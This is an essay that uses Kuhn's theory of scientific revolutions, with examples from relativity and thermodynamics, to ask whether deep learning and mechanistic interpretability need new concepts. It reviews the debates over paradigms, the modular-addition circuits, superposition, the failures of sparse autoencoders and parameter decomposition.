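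A revolution can also lose explanations. Chemists before Antoine Lavoisier believed that metals contain phlogiston, a substance that burning releases, and this explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Lavoisier's chemistry couldn't explain this resemblance, and for much of the nineteenth century chemists didn't count that as a fault. If deep learning gets a new framework, people could likewise stop pursuing questions they now want answered, such as what a given unit in a network represents.

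Kuhn's most disputed claim is that a word can change meaning in a revolution while everyone keeps using it. *The Nature and Necessity of Scientific Revolutions*, a chapter of his 1962 book, uses "mass" as an example. Physicists usually regard Newton's mechanics as the special case of Einstein's in which everything moves much more slowly than light. Kuhn agreed that the formulas match at low speeds, but he denied that the low-speed formulas are Newton's laws, because their symbols still stand for Einstein's quantities. Newton's mass is conserved, whereas Einstein's can be converted into energy.

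Suppose two 1 kg lumps of clay fly towards each other, each at 0.6 times the speed of light, and stick together. In Newton's mechanics, the combined lump has a mass of 2 kg. In Einstein's, each lump contributes 1/√(1 − 0.6²), or 1.25 kg, so the combined lump has a mass of 2.5 kg. The extra half kilogram comes from the lumps' kinetic energy. In a head-on crash between two one-tonne cars, each travelling at 30 m/s, the extra mass is about ten billionths of a gram.

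The physicist Steven Weinberg made the main objection to Kuhn in The New York Review of Books in 1998. Physicists learn Newtonian mechanics first and keep using it after they learn relativity, so they can evidently move between the two. Weinberg added that "mass" now usually means rest mass, which doesn't depend on how a body moves, and that people before Einstein understood mass in much the same way. He divided theories into a "hard" part and a "soft" part. The hard part is mainly the equations, along with an understanding of how to measure the quantities in them and where they apply. The soft part is the picture of reality that people use to explain why the equations work. Weinberg thought that revolutions change the soft part and that the hard part of a mature theory is permanent.

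Physicists can understand both theories, as Weinberg says, but the concept of rest mass doesn't remove the difference between them. Each lump of clay has a rest mass of 1 kg and the combined lump has a rest mass of 2.5 kg, so rest masses don't add the way Newtonian masses do. This supports a more modest version of Kuhn's claim, that a revolution can invalidate some of the inferences people draw from a word while leaving most measurements and formulas as they were.

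Other critics doubt the stages themselves. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued in 1970 that scientists revise their concepts more often, and less dramatically, than Kuhn supposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the discovery of DNA's structure as a revolution that began without an anomaly. The double helix transformed biology because it immediately suggested how genes could be copied. A field can therefore change completely without a crisis, and deep learning might too.

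Kuhn later narrowed his claim. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* describes how he first saw a broad mismatch of methods, observations and concepts between paradigms, and later only a failure of translation limited to small groups of terms. In this later view, a science sorts its subject matter into kinds, and a revolution re-sorts it into new kinds that cut across the old ones. A scientist can learn both systems, like two languages, without being able to translate exactly between them. Kuhn also thought that such differences keep neighbouring specialities apart, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Researchers who study training and researchers who study trained networks could therefore end up with separate frameworks without a crisis in either field.

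### Relativity: old formulas with a new meaning

Most physicists in the late nineteenth century believed that light travels through a substance called the ether. If the Earth moves through the ether, the measured speed of light should depend on the direction of the measurement. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this effect and didn't find it. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz proposed that bodies moving through the ether shrink in the direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. In his theory, a rod of length L₀ moving at speed v has the length

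L = L₀√(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At 0.6c, a one-metre rod shrinks to 80 cm.

Einstein's theory of 1905 contains the same formula, but v has a different meaning in it, as Carrier (2004), in *Semantic Incommensurability and Empirical Comparability*, points out. For Lorentz, v is the rod's speed through the ether. For Einstein there is no state of absolute rest, and v is the rod's speed relative to the observer who measures it. The two therefore judge the same situations differently:

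| Rod | Observer | Lorentz | Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| at rest in the ether | at rest in the ether | nothing shrinks | nothing shrinks |
| moving | at rest in the ether | the rod shrinks | each finds the other shortened |
| at rest in the ether | moving | the observer shrinks | each finds the other shortened |
| moving | moving alongside | both shrink, so nobody notices | nothing shrinks |

Lorentz counts a rod moving through the ether as shrunken even if the observer moves with it, while Einstein counts a rod as shrunken only if it and the observer are moving relative to each other. The two categories of shrunken rods overlap, but neither contains the other, as in Kuhn's later account of scientific revolutions.

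The French mathematician Henri Poincaré came closer to Einstein's theory than Lorentz did. Nielsen said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Poincaré seems to have grasped both principles from which Einstein derived it: that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and that all of them measure the same speed of light. But in about 1909 Poincaré still thought some force squeezes moving bodies. Nielsen guessed that Poincaré knew too much to give up the older picture, though he added that some historians would disagree.

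Einstein's interpretation needed fewer assumptions and made a bolder claim. Lorentz had to assume that the forces holding a solid body together change with motion in the same way as electrical forces. He expected the motion to be undetectable in "many" electromagnetic effects, but not necessarily all. Einstein's principle covers every force and phenomenon, including those nobody had yet studied, so it is easier to prove wrong.

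It took decades for experiments to separate the two interpretations. In 1932 Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike repeated the 1887 experiment with an apparatus whose two arms had different lengths, L₁ and L₂. If bodies shrink but clocks run as usual, light takes longer to go along one arm and back than along the other, by

Δt = 2(L₁ − L₂)/(c√(1 − v²/c²))

This difference should vary over the year as the Earth's speed through the ether changes, but the experiment showed no variation. The result makes sense if the vibrations of the light source slow down by the same factor, so that the factor cancels. Lorentz's equations already contained a "local time" that could do this, but Nielsen thinks Lorentz regarded it as a mathematical convenience. In about 1940, physicists found that muons, short-lived particles produced high in the atmosphere, decay more slowly when they move fast. The muons were actually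 decaying according to local time. Patel pointed out on the podcast that most physicists had accepted Einstein's interpretation before they had such evidence.

This history suggests that a new framework for deep learning might contain few new equations. Researchers may already be using some of the right formulas while misinterpreting one of the quantities in them.

### Thermodynamics: a correct limit from a false premise

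Engineers built steam engines long before anyone had a sound theory of heat. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and James Watt greatly improved the design in the 1760s. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work any engine could get from a given amount of heat. Like many people at the time, he treated heat as caloric, a fluid that nobody could create or destroy. In his theory, caloric did work as it fell from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, much as falling water turns a mill wheel.

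Carnot imagined an ideal engine that can also run backwards, using work to raise caloric from cold to hot. Suppose this engine does 20 units of work when 100 units of caloric fall from the boiler to the condenser, and a second engine does 25 units of work from the same fall. The second engine could use 20 of its 25 units to drive the ideal engine backwards, which would return all the caloric to the boiler. Five units of work would be left over, and nothing else would have changed. Since this would be perpetual motion, Carnot concluded that no engine can do more work than the reversible one from the same fall, and that the limit depends only on the temperatures of the boiler and condenser.

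Carnot's conclusion is correct, but heat isn't a conserved fluid. In the 1840s James Joule showed that work turns into heat at a fixed rate. An engine does the reverse, converting some of the heat it takes in to work. The ideal engine therefore passes only 80 units of heat to the condenser, and its rival passes 75. If the rival again drives the ideal engine backwards, the boiler has no net change in heat, the condenser loses 5 units of heat, and 5 units of work come out. This no longer creates energy from nothing, so his argument fails. In the early 1850s Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, justified the conclusion with a separate principle, the second law of thermodynamics. In Thomson's version, no engine can keep running just by taking heat from a single body and turning all of it into work.

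The new theory also gave a formula that Carnot didn't have. If we measure temperature T from absolute zero, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

With a boiler at 373 kelvins (100 °C) and a condenser at 298 kelvins (25 °C), the limit is 20 percent, as in the example. An ideal engine releases less heat than it takes in, but heat divided by temperature stays the same, since 100/373 and 80/298 are both about 0.268. Clausius named this quantity entropy in 1865. Carnot's caloric had combined heat and entropy, just as the "force" of a moving body had once covered both momentum and kinetic energy.

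Kuhn argued from this history that physicists could accept energy conservation only after rejecting the caloric theory. That seems right, but Carnot's limit survived the change, as Weinberg would expect of the "hard" (durable) part of a theory.

We should therefore read the argument's second premise as allowing good results to come before good concepts. Engineers had been building working engines for more than a century, and Carnot had found a correct universal limit on their efficiency, before anyone had the concept of entropy. The new concepts explained why the limit holds, let physicists calculate it, and extended it from engines to chemical reactions and much else. The comparison with thermodynamics can't show whether today's scaling laws are like Carnot's result, which a later theory kept and explained, or more like an engineer's table of how much coal each engine burned.

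### Whether interpretability already has a paradigm

The most explicit argument over Kuhn's terms concerns mechanistic interpretability. In 2024 Daniel Tan argued that this field lacks good paradigms. Without them, he reasoned, incompatible explanations can fit the same data, and researchers may lack the concepts to recognise what they have found. He repeated a thought experiment by Lucius Bushnaq about a network with a feature that tracks entropy. Researchers who had never heard of entropy would see the feature respond to warmth and to the mixing of two gases, and would probably conclude that it stood for several unrelated things.

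Tan scored the leading candidates out of five on how well evidence or proof supports them, how widely they apply, and how well further work can build on them:

| Candidate | Support | Generality | Basis for further work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical framework for transformer circuits: rewrites the network as a sum of simpler paths | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Linear representation hypothesis: networks represent properties as directions in the space of activations | 3 | 2 | 2 |
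| Superposition hypothesis: networks represent more features than they have units | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Singular learning theory: a statistical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The scores are Tan's own quick judgements, and he had little confidence in those for singular learning theory. His reasons for them are more informative. He complained that people mostly invoke the linear representation hypothesis after finding a direction that fits it. When they look for a direction and don't find one, they can't tell whether the hypothesis is wrong or their data were poor.

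The mathematical framework scored almost full marks on Tan's three criteria, but he considered it insufficient because it describes networks at too low a level. He compared it to a complete chemical description of an organism, from which we couldn't tell whether the organism has goals. A framework can therefore meet all three criteria and still not help us answer the questions people most want to ask. Tan's list needs a fourth criterion, which is whether the framework's concepts are at the right level for those questions.

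In June 2025, Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher at the company Goodfire, argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the field already has a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. Interpretability researchers took many of their methods from these fields, as well as the ideas that networks represent things and that a representation can be spread over many units. They look for the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with neurons in 1959, and they switch off parts of a network as neuroscientists disable parts of a brain. The standards of success are also similar. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network in 2021.

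Sharkey divided the field's history into two "waves", or small paradigms. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers could make a contribution just by showing that networks contain structure that people can interpret. The anomaly in this wave was that many units respond to several unrelated things. The second wave began in 2022, when researchers started to explain such units by superposition. They then began using sparse autoencoders to separate the mixed features. Sharkey thought that this wave had entered a crisis by 2025, because researchers still had no satisfactory definition of a feature and the new methods had given mixed results in practical tasks. He suggested that splitting up a network's parameters instead of its activations might lead to a third wave, but he stressed that it had not yet done so.

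He also called his main claim subjective and accepted that the field could reasonably count as pre-paradigmatic if we regard it as a branch of machine learning. He noted that some researchers remained committed to the second wave and were still making progress within it.

The replies to Sharkey's post challenged both the history and its usefulness. The researcher Adam Shai agreed that the field had inherited its ideas from neuroscience, but he thought the problem went deeper than the difficulty of experimenting on brains. Experiments on artificial networks are easy, so he took the limited progress there as weak evidence that the inherited framework is wrong. The evidence is weak because the field is young and large networks are hard to study for other reasons. Sharkey replied that the slow progress of neuroscience doesn't show how far the right framework is from current ideas.

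Shai also rewrote Sharkey's argument for splitting up parameters, replacing "parameters" with "activations". The new version sounded almost as good, so he asked why Sharkey's method should count as a departure from the old paradigm. Sharkey answered that he had never called the method a new paradigm, and that it should resemble the second wave because he and his colleagues had designed it to solve the second wave's problems.

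A commenter with a background in neuroscience doubted that the inheritance was distinctive, because many of the borrowed ideas date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped, and researchers in nearly every science disable parts of a system to see what happens. Another commenter complained that Sharkey's history left out earlier research on explaining machine learning models, which had already run into some of the same failures.

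A commenter also objected that an unsatisfactory paradigm is no better than none. The commenter wanted a word for a field with "no remotely satisfactory paradigm" for the problems that matter, and took this to be what people mean by "pre-paradigmatic". Tan answered that they could simply say the field lacks good paradigms. Shai asked what a typical researcher should do differently if Sharkey was right, and Sharkey replied that he wasn't sure the question made much practical difference.

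### Whether the analogy predicts anything

Tan and Sharkey agree on most of the facts. Both think that the definition of a feature is unsatisfactory and that sparse autoencoders leave important questions open. Tan says the field lacks a good paradigm, while Sharkey says it has a paradigm in crisis. If both descriptions fit the same evidence, choosing between them doesn't help us predict what will happen next.

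Sharkey's waves make the scheme even more flexible, since almost any change of method could count as a small revolution. The end of the first crisis he describes also doesn't fit Kuhn's account well, because interpretability researchers got out of it by borrowing old ideas, without any new framework. Sharkey says neuroscientists had known about neurons with mixed responses since perhaps 1998 and had published the method behind sparse autoencoders in 1996.

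Kuhn's account provides some tests of a proposed successor. A new paradigm should solve most of the anomalies that caused the crisis and keep nearly all of the old one's power to solve quantitative problems. It should also supply new puzzles that people can solve by imitating the first success, and win over researchers from rival schools. These tests are useful once a proposal exists, but we can't use them to predict whether or when one will appear. Kuhn thought that no rule determines how serious an anomaly is. A theory can also arrive very long after the technology it explains, as Clausius's did after Newcomen's engine.

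The choice of examples is also weak. Newton, Einstein and Clausius are famous because their concepts worked. A fair comparison would include searches that led nowhere and unifying concepts that failed, such as phlogiston, which connected burning, metals and acids. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel read from an essay by the economist John Maynard Keynes on Newton's unpublished writings about alchemy and theology. Keynes found the same "careful learning, accurate method" in them as in the *Principia*, and Newton wrote nearly all of them during the 25 years of his mathematical work. This work produced nothing comparable to his mechanics, so even Newton's care and talent don't guarantee that there are good concepts to find.

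Some fields may never settle on a paradigm. After 1962, social scientists eagerly took up Kuhn's account, partly because it let them present a discipline full of competing schools as a science in its infancy. Kuhn doubted that all of these disciplines would mature, because societies change and so need new interpretations, whereas the planets stay much the same. Deep learning is partly like each case, because engineers keep changing network designs but still train the networks by versions of gradient descent. This gives some reason to expect lasting concepts for training sooner than for what trained networks compute.

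Hindsight also makes the successful cases look tidier than they were. Max Planck introduced the quantum of energy in 1900 as a step in a calculation. According to Kuhn's history, Planck didn't accept that energy really changes in jumps until 1908, after Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest had insisted on it. Later in life, Planck misremembered this and thought he had been more revolutionary than he was. Weinberg said he had made a similar mistake about Planck until he read Kuhn's book. If even Planck could misjudge his own work, deep learning researchers today could be using an important new concept without recognising it, and their discontent with the old ones is only weak evidence that a revolution is near.

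## Whether features and circuits are adequate concepts

The argument's third premise needs a more direct test than researchers' discontent, and the obvious vocabulary to test is that of mechanistic interpretability. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that a network represents. A circuit is a group of connected features or components that carries out a step of the computation. Researchers have used these terms to explain at least one small network almost completely.

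### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised them, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data it could also add nearly all the other pairs correctly.

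Nanda and colleagues then worked out its method from the weights and activations. The network places each number on a circle. If k is a whole number and w = 2πk/113, the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), and adding 1 to a turns the point through the angle w. The network combines the points for a and b by the rules of trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

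Then it computes a score for each possible answer c from 0 to 112:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. Every other c scores lower, but sometimes only slightly. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gives an angle of 112/113 of a turn and a score of 0.998. The network therefore adds waves for several values of k, which in the main experiment were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five waves have equal weight, the right answer's total is 5, while the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, gets only 2.59.

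Several kinds of evidence support this account. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95 percent of frequencies improved it slightly. The researchers also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five waves. The sum accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the scores and did the task slightly better than the network, lowering the loss on new pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

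Later work has begun to explain why training finds this method. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) traced the method to gradient descent's known tendency to widen the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicted that a simplified network would pick up the waves in separate steps. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed individual units. A unit's random starting weights mix all the frequencies. A frequency grows faster if it starts larger and if its waves in the unit's input and output weights are better aligned. Small early advantages grow exponentially until one frequency dominates the unit. Each unit gives a noisy signal, but the units that share a frequency have evenly spread phases, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds their outputs. The main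 proofs cover a two-layer network that starts with small weights and whose units square their input, though experiments with ordinary units showed the same pattern.

This is the strongest example supporting the use of "feature" and "circuit" as concepts. The features are sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and the circuit is the series of steps that combines them. Researchers can identify the frequencies from the weights, from the activations, or by removing them and observing the effect. The results agree, much as two ways of measuring mass agree.

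### Two circuits that may be one

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that some networks add in a different way. They called this method the "Pizza" and used "Clock" for the one that Nanda and colleagues had found. A Clock network adds the two angles, while a Pizza network averages the two points on the circle. Both circuits could occur in the same network. Training seemed able to produce quite different algorithms for one simple task.

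McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the two circuits are versions of one algorithm. Each unit responds to a group of numbers that includes the right answer. Units with different frequencies pick out different groups, and only the right answer belongs to all of them. The researchers predicted from this that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and their experiments confirmed it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) then examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. The Clock network's activations formed the same flat disc as the Pizza network's, although the disc was supposed to distinguish the two.

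McCracken and colleagues compare the two circuits to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. Whether such programs count as the same algorithm depends on how much detail we consider, and the concept of a circuit doesn't specify how much that should be. Two teams can therefore agree on every weight and activation and still disagree about how many algorithms there are.

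Multiplication modulo 113 led to a different mistake. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that networks trained to multiply use all the frequencies equally, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that the apparent messiness came from the analysis. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so we can label each number by its exponent and multiply numbers by adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 243, or 17 modulo 113.

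When Nguyen ordered the numbers by their exponents, four frequencies stood out where there had seemed to be none. Of the network's 512 hidden units, 496 had more than 85 percent of their activity at a single frequency, compared with none in the old order. About 80 percent of the networks trained from other random starts used the same method. The earlier measurements were correct, but more of them would only have confirmed the misleading result. Researchers didn't need a new concept to fix this, since mathematicians have long known about these exponents, called discrete logarithms.

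### What counts as a feature

In both arithmetic networks, mathematics already supplied a good description of the task. Nobody has such a description of language, so researchers who study language models depend more heavily on a general definition of "feature". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three:

- A feature is any function of the input. This is too broad, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two.
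- A feature is a property that people can understand. This is too narrow, because AlphaFold might use a chemical structure that no one has recognised yet.
- A feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a single unit. Elhage and colleagues preferred this definition but admitted that it is slightly circular.

The third definition is also hard to apply, since we would need the larger network to check it. In practice, people often use "feature" for whatever a sparse autoencoder finds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that some researchers call these items "latents" instead, because "feature" already has several meanings.

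Under the linear representation hypothesis, a stronger feature moves the activations further in that feature's direction, and the network represents several features at once by adding these movements. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version, that some features work this way, from a strong version, that all do. Experiments support the weak version and have shown that the strong version is false for some models.

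If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 768 units could represent at most 768 features. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks exceed this limit by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea by training a small network to store five features in two numbers and recover them. When all five features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in separate directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

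To model the pentagon, we give each feature an arrow of length 1 and space the arrows 72 degrees apart. We read a feature by measuring how far the stored point lies along that feature's arrow.

| Feature | Direction | Reading when only feature 1 is present | Reading when features 1 and 3 are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
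| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

If each output unit ignores any reading up to 0.31, the network correctly outputs feature 1 when only that feature is present. But when features 1 and 3 are both present, it outputs only feature 2, which is absent. Superposition therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is present 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 8 percent of cases, but this rises to 81 percent if each is present half the time.

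More recent work has turned this into something like a small theory. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) compares the effective number of features a network represents with its number of dimensions. The features' directions can all be at right angles until this number exceeds the number of dimensions, after which they have to overlap and some features may still be lost. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) explains why the directions form regular figures such as pentagons. Networks of this kind use almost all of their capacity, and the features then fall into separate subspaces and spread out evenly within each.

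In these toy networks, "feature" has a clear meaning because the researchers chose the features. In a language model, they have to discover them.

### What sparse autoencoders get wrong

A sparse autoencoder tries to reverse superposition. It has a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, often many more than there are dimensions, and it rewrites each activation vector x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

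where most of the numbers z are zero. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many items at once. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate an item and try to say what it stands for.

Sparse autoencoders lose a surprising amount of information when they reconstruct a model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million items. The model's loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power. Much of the missing information is predictable from the original activations, so it isn't just noise.

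Some features also don't fit on a single line. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, and the months around another. When they moved the activations to a different point on the circle, the models' answers to questions about dates changed to match. If the seven days are evenly spaced, Tuesday and Sunday both lie 0.62 of the way along the direction that points to Monday, so no model could tell them apart by that direction alone. A dictionary could list each day separately, but it would leave out their order, which a model needs to work out what comes two days after Monday. The network that adds modulo 113 also uses circles, and Nanda and colleagues described them without difficulty as pairs of sines and cosines. We could allow features to have more than one dimension, but researchers would still need a way to decide where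 one feature ends and another begins.

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad item, such as "cat", with several narrow ones, such as "Siamese", "Persian" and "Maine Coon". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measured this in transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. When the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 items, the number of items in use grew almost in proportion. A geometric check confirmed that most of this growth came from splitting, not from newly discovered features. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one item for each training example, which would explain nothing. Some researchers don't consider splitting a problem, since both "cat" and "Siamese" are useful categories.

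Feature absorption is a more serious problem. Suppose a dictionary has one item for words that begin with "e" and another for the word "elephant". The word "elephant" should activate both, but the autoencoder can reduce its penalty by including the first-letter information in the "elephant" item. The first item then means "begins with e, except for elephant". A researcher who looked only at typical examples would probably think the first item tracked the letter correctly. David Chanin and colleagues found errors of this kind in 2024, in experiments on how models represent the first letters of words.

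In 2025, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues tested whether splitting ends at some smallest set of features. They trained a second sparse autoencoder on the dictionary of the first, and it broke many items down further. An item for Einstein, for example, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also found that small dictionaries miss some information that larger ones contain. So a larger dictionary is more complete, but we can't assume that its items are the basic units.

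The results in practical tasks have also been disappointing. In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Classifiers that used a few items from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary did worse than a simple linear probe on the original activations, especially on types of request that weren't in the training data. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey describes this as the setback that finally brought on the field's crisis.

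This result is weaker evidence against features than it might seem, because a probe learns from labelled examples only to separate two classes and so should be hard to beat at that task. Sharkey and colleagues give other possible reasons for such failures, such as a dictionary that is too small or training data that is too narrow. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text usually had no good item for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text did. In another case, a single item was more accurate than the official labels of a standard language dataset. But a dictionary whose items depend on its training text is a poor guide to a network's basic parts.

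### The chip that neuroscientists could not explain

Complete data and good experiments don't guarantee that people will find the right parts of a system. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this on the 6502 microprocessor, a chip that engineers fully understand and that was used in home computers and game consoles in the 1970s and 1980s. They simulated every transistor in the chip while it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed it with standard neuroscience methods.

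In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time. Some were necessary for only one of the games. These transistors carry out simple operations that aren't specific to any game, but if the chip had been a brain, researchers might have concluded that it contained "Donkey Kong transistors". The chip is organised into parts such as registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which adds them. Jonas and Kording also found patterns in the data with their other methods, but none of those methods revealed this organisation.

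An engineer might interpret the same experiment correctly, because engineers know what a register is. Bushnaq imagines a similar case, in which a network has a feature for entropy. A better thermometer would not help people who had never heard of entropy. Nguyen's multiplication network is a real example of the same mistake, except that the missing concept was available in a mathematics textbook.

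Interpretability researchers have some advantages over neuroscientists who study damaged brains. They can trace how one part's output affects another and build a replacement from their explanation, as Nanda and colleagues did with the five waves. The comparison with the chip is therefore most worrying where researchers only collect the inputs that activate an item and name it.

### Starting from mechanisms

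Most researchers look for features first and then ask how the network computes with them. A group that includes Bushnaq and Sharkey has proposed reversing this order. In their method, parameter decomposition, researchers first divide the network's parameters into mechanisms and then define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

The first version of the method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), used three criteria. The parts must add up to the network's original parameters, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should involve as little computation as possible. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept these criteria but found the parts with a different procedure.

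Bushnaq and colleagues added a stricter test. If some parts are irrelevant to an input, we should be able to remove any combination of them without changing the output. Suppose one part adds 1 to a result and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the result unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as relevant. Without this test, a method could invent a separate part for every training example and switch on only that part when the example appeared. The result would be a lookup table that contained no information about how the network works. Researchers can't try every combination, so they test random ones and use an optimiser to search for those that change the output most.

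The team applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its weight matrices into pieces that each read from one direction in the activations and write to another. About 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text.

The method did well on feature splitting. When the team varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counting only pieces active at least once in a million tokens. The method also handled computations spread over several attention heads, the parallel units with which a transformer gathers information from earlier in the text. Researchers often identify one head as the "previous token head" because it mostly attends to the token one step back. In this model, a pair of pieces spanning several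 heads produced much of the attention to the previous token. Removing the pair's contribution largely eliminated attention to recent words in all the heads that had attended to them.

Other results were weaker. With only the pieces that the method marked as important, the model performed about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 percent of its training. The adversarial search also changed the output drastically by removing supposedly irrelevant pieces. On a standard scale where identical outputs score zero, the difference between the original and altered outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is desirable, since an adversary can exploit faint effects that hardly matter in practice, but they can't yet say how much robustness is enough.

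They also acknowledge a deeper problem, which is that they have no general way to measure how simple a computation is. Instead, they penalise things that probably go along with complexity, such as how often a piece is active. In some of their decompositions, one piece seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, the kind of mixture that features were meant to eliminate. The new definition depends on what "simple" means, so it is progress only if simplicity turns out to be easier to define than "feature" was.

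### New words for people and models

Hewitt and colleagues call for new words, and the best evidence they cite comes from chess. Researchers studying the program AlphaZero extracted concepts that human players did not have and taught them to four top grandmasters. Machines can therefore contain concepts that people do not yet have but can learn.

In their own trial, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, one of Google's language models, training only the list of numbers that represents each word. One word was meant to make the model obey requests for responses of a minimum length. Gemma never met the minimum in the test without this word, but often did when it was included.

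Another new word stood for variety. The researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within 10 attempts 69 percent of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20 percent chance of finding the number even within 100 attempts. The new word raised that chance greatly. A third word stood for responses that Gemma would rate as good. When asked for responses that were "extremely good" in this sense, Gemma gave its own answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when asked for the opposite. The difference is small, and Gemma strongly tended to give everything a 4.

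A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tested seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, the new words closed 92 percent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the behaviour in the training examples. The researchers also asked the model what each word meant and used its description in place of the word. The longer descriptions closed 83 percent of the gap, so the model could often explain its new word in ordinary English.

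The researchers trained a word to make Gemma answer in a single sentence, and when they asked Gemma for synonyms, it oddly suggested "lack". When they then asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Both models evidently associate "lack" with brevity in a way that English speakers don't.

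This supports the claim that models and people group things differently. But the researchers trained most of the new words on concepts they could already name, and "lack" was an accidental discovery about a familiar idea. The method gives people a convenient way to refer to a pattern of behaviour, but it does not show which parts of the network produce it.

### New concepts or better tools

Most of the anomalies don't require new basic concepts. Absorption is a side effect of penalising the number of active items, and parameter decomposition avoided splitting in a small model by using a different standard for the parts. Circular features need a broader definition, which is easy to give mathematically. Reordering the numbers cleared up the confusion about multiplication.

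The finding that dictionary items aren't basic and the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza raise a different problem. A more accurate autoencoder would not settle whether "Einstein" is one feature or three, because researchers have not agreed on what would make either answer correct. The third premise looks right here. "Feature" can mean a property of the input, a direction in the activations or an item in a dictionary. Nobody has to distinguish these in the network that adds modulo 113, because they largely coincide there, but in a language model they often differ, so a claim about one may be false of the others. The word "force" caused similar trouble when it meant both momentum and kinetic energy.

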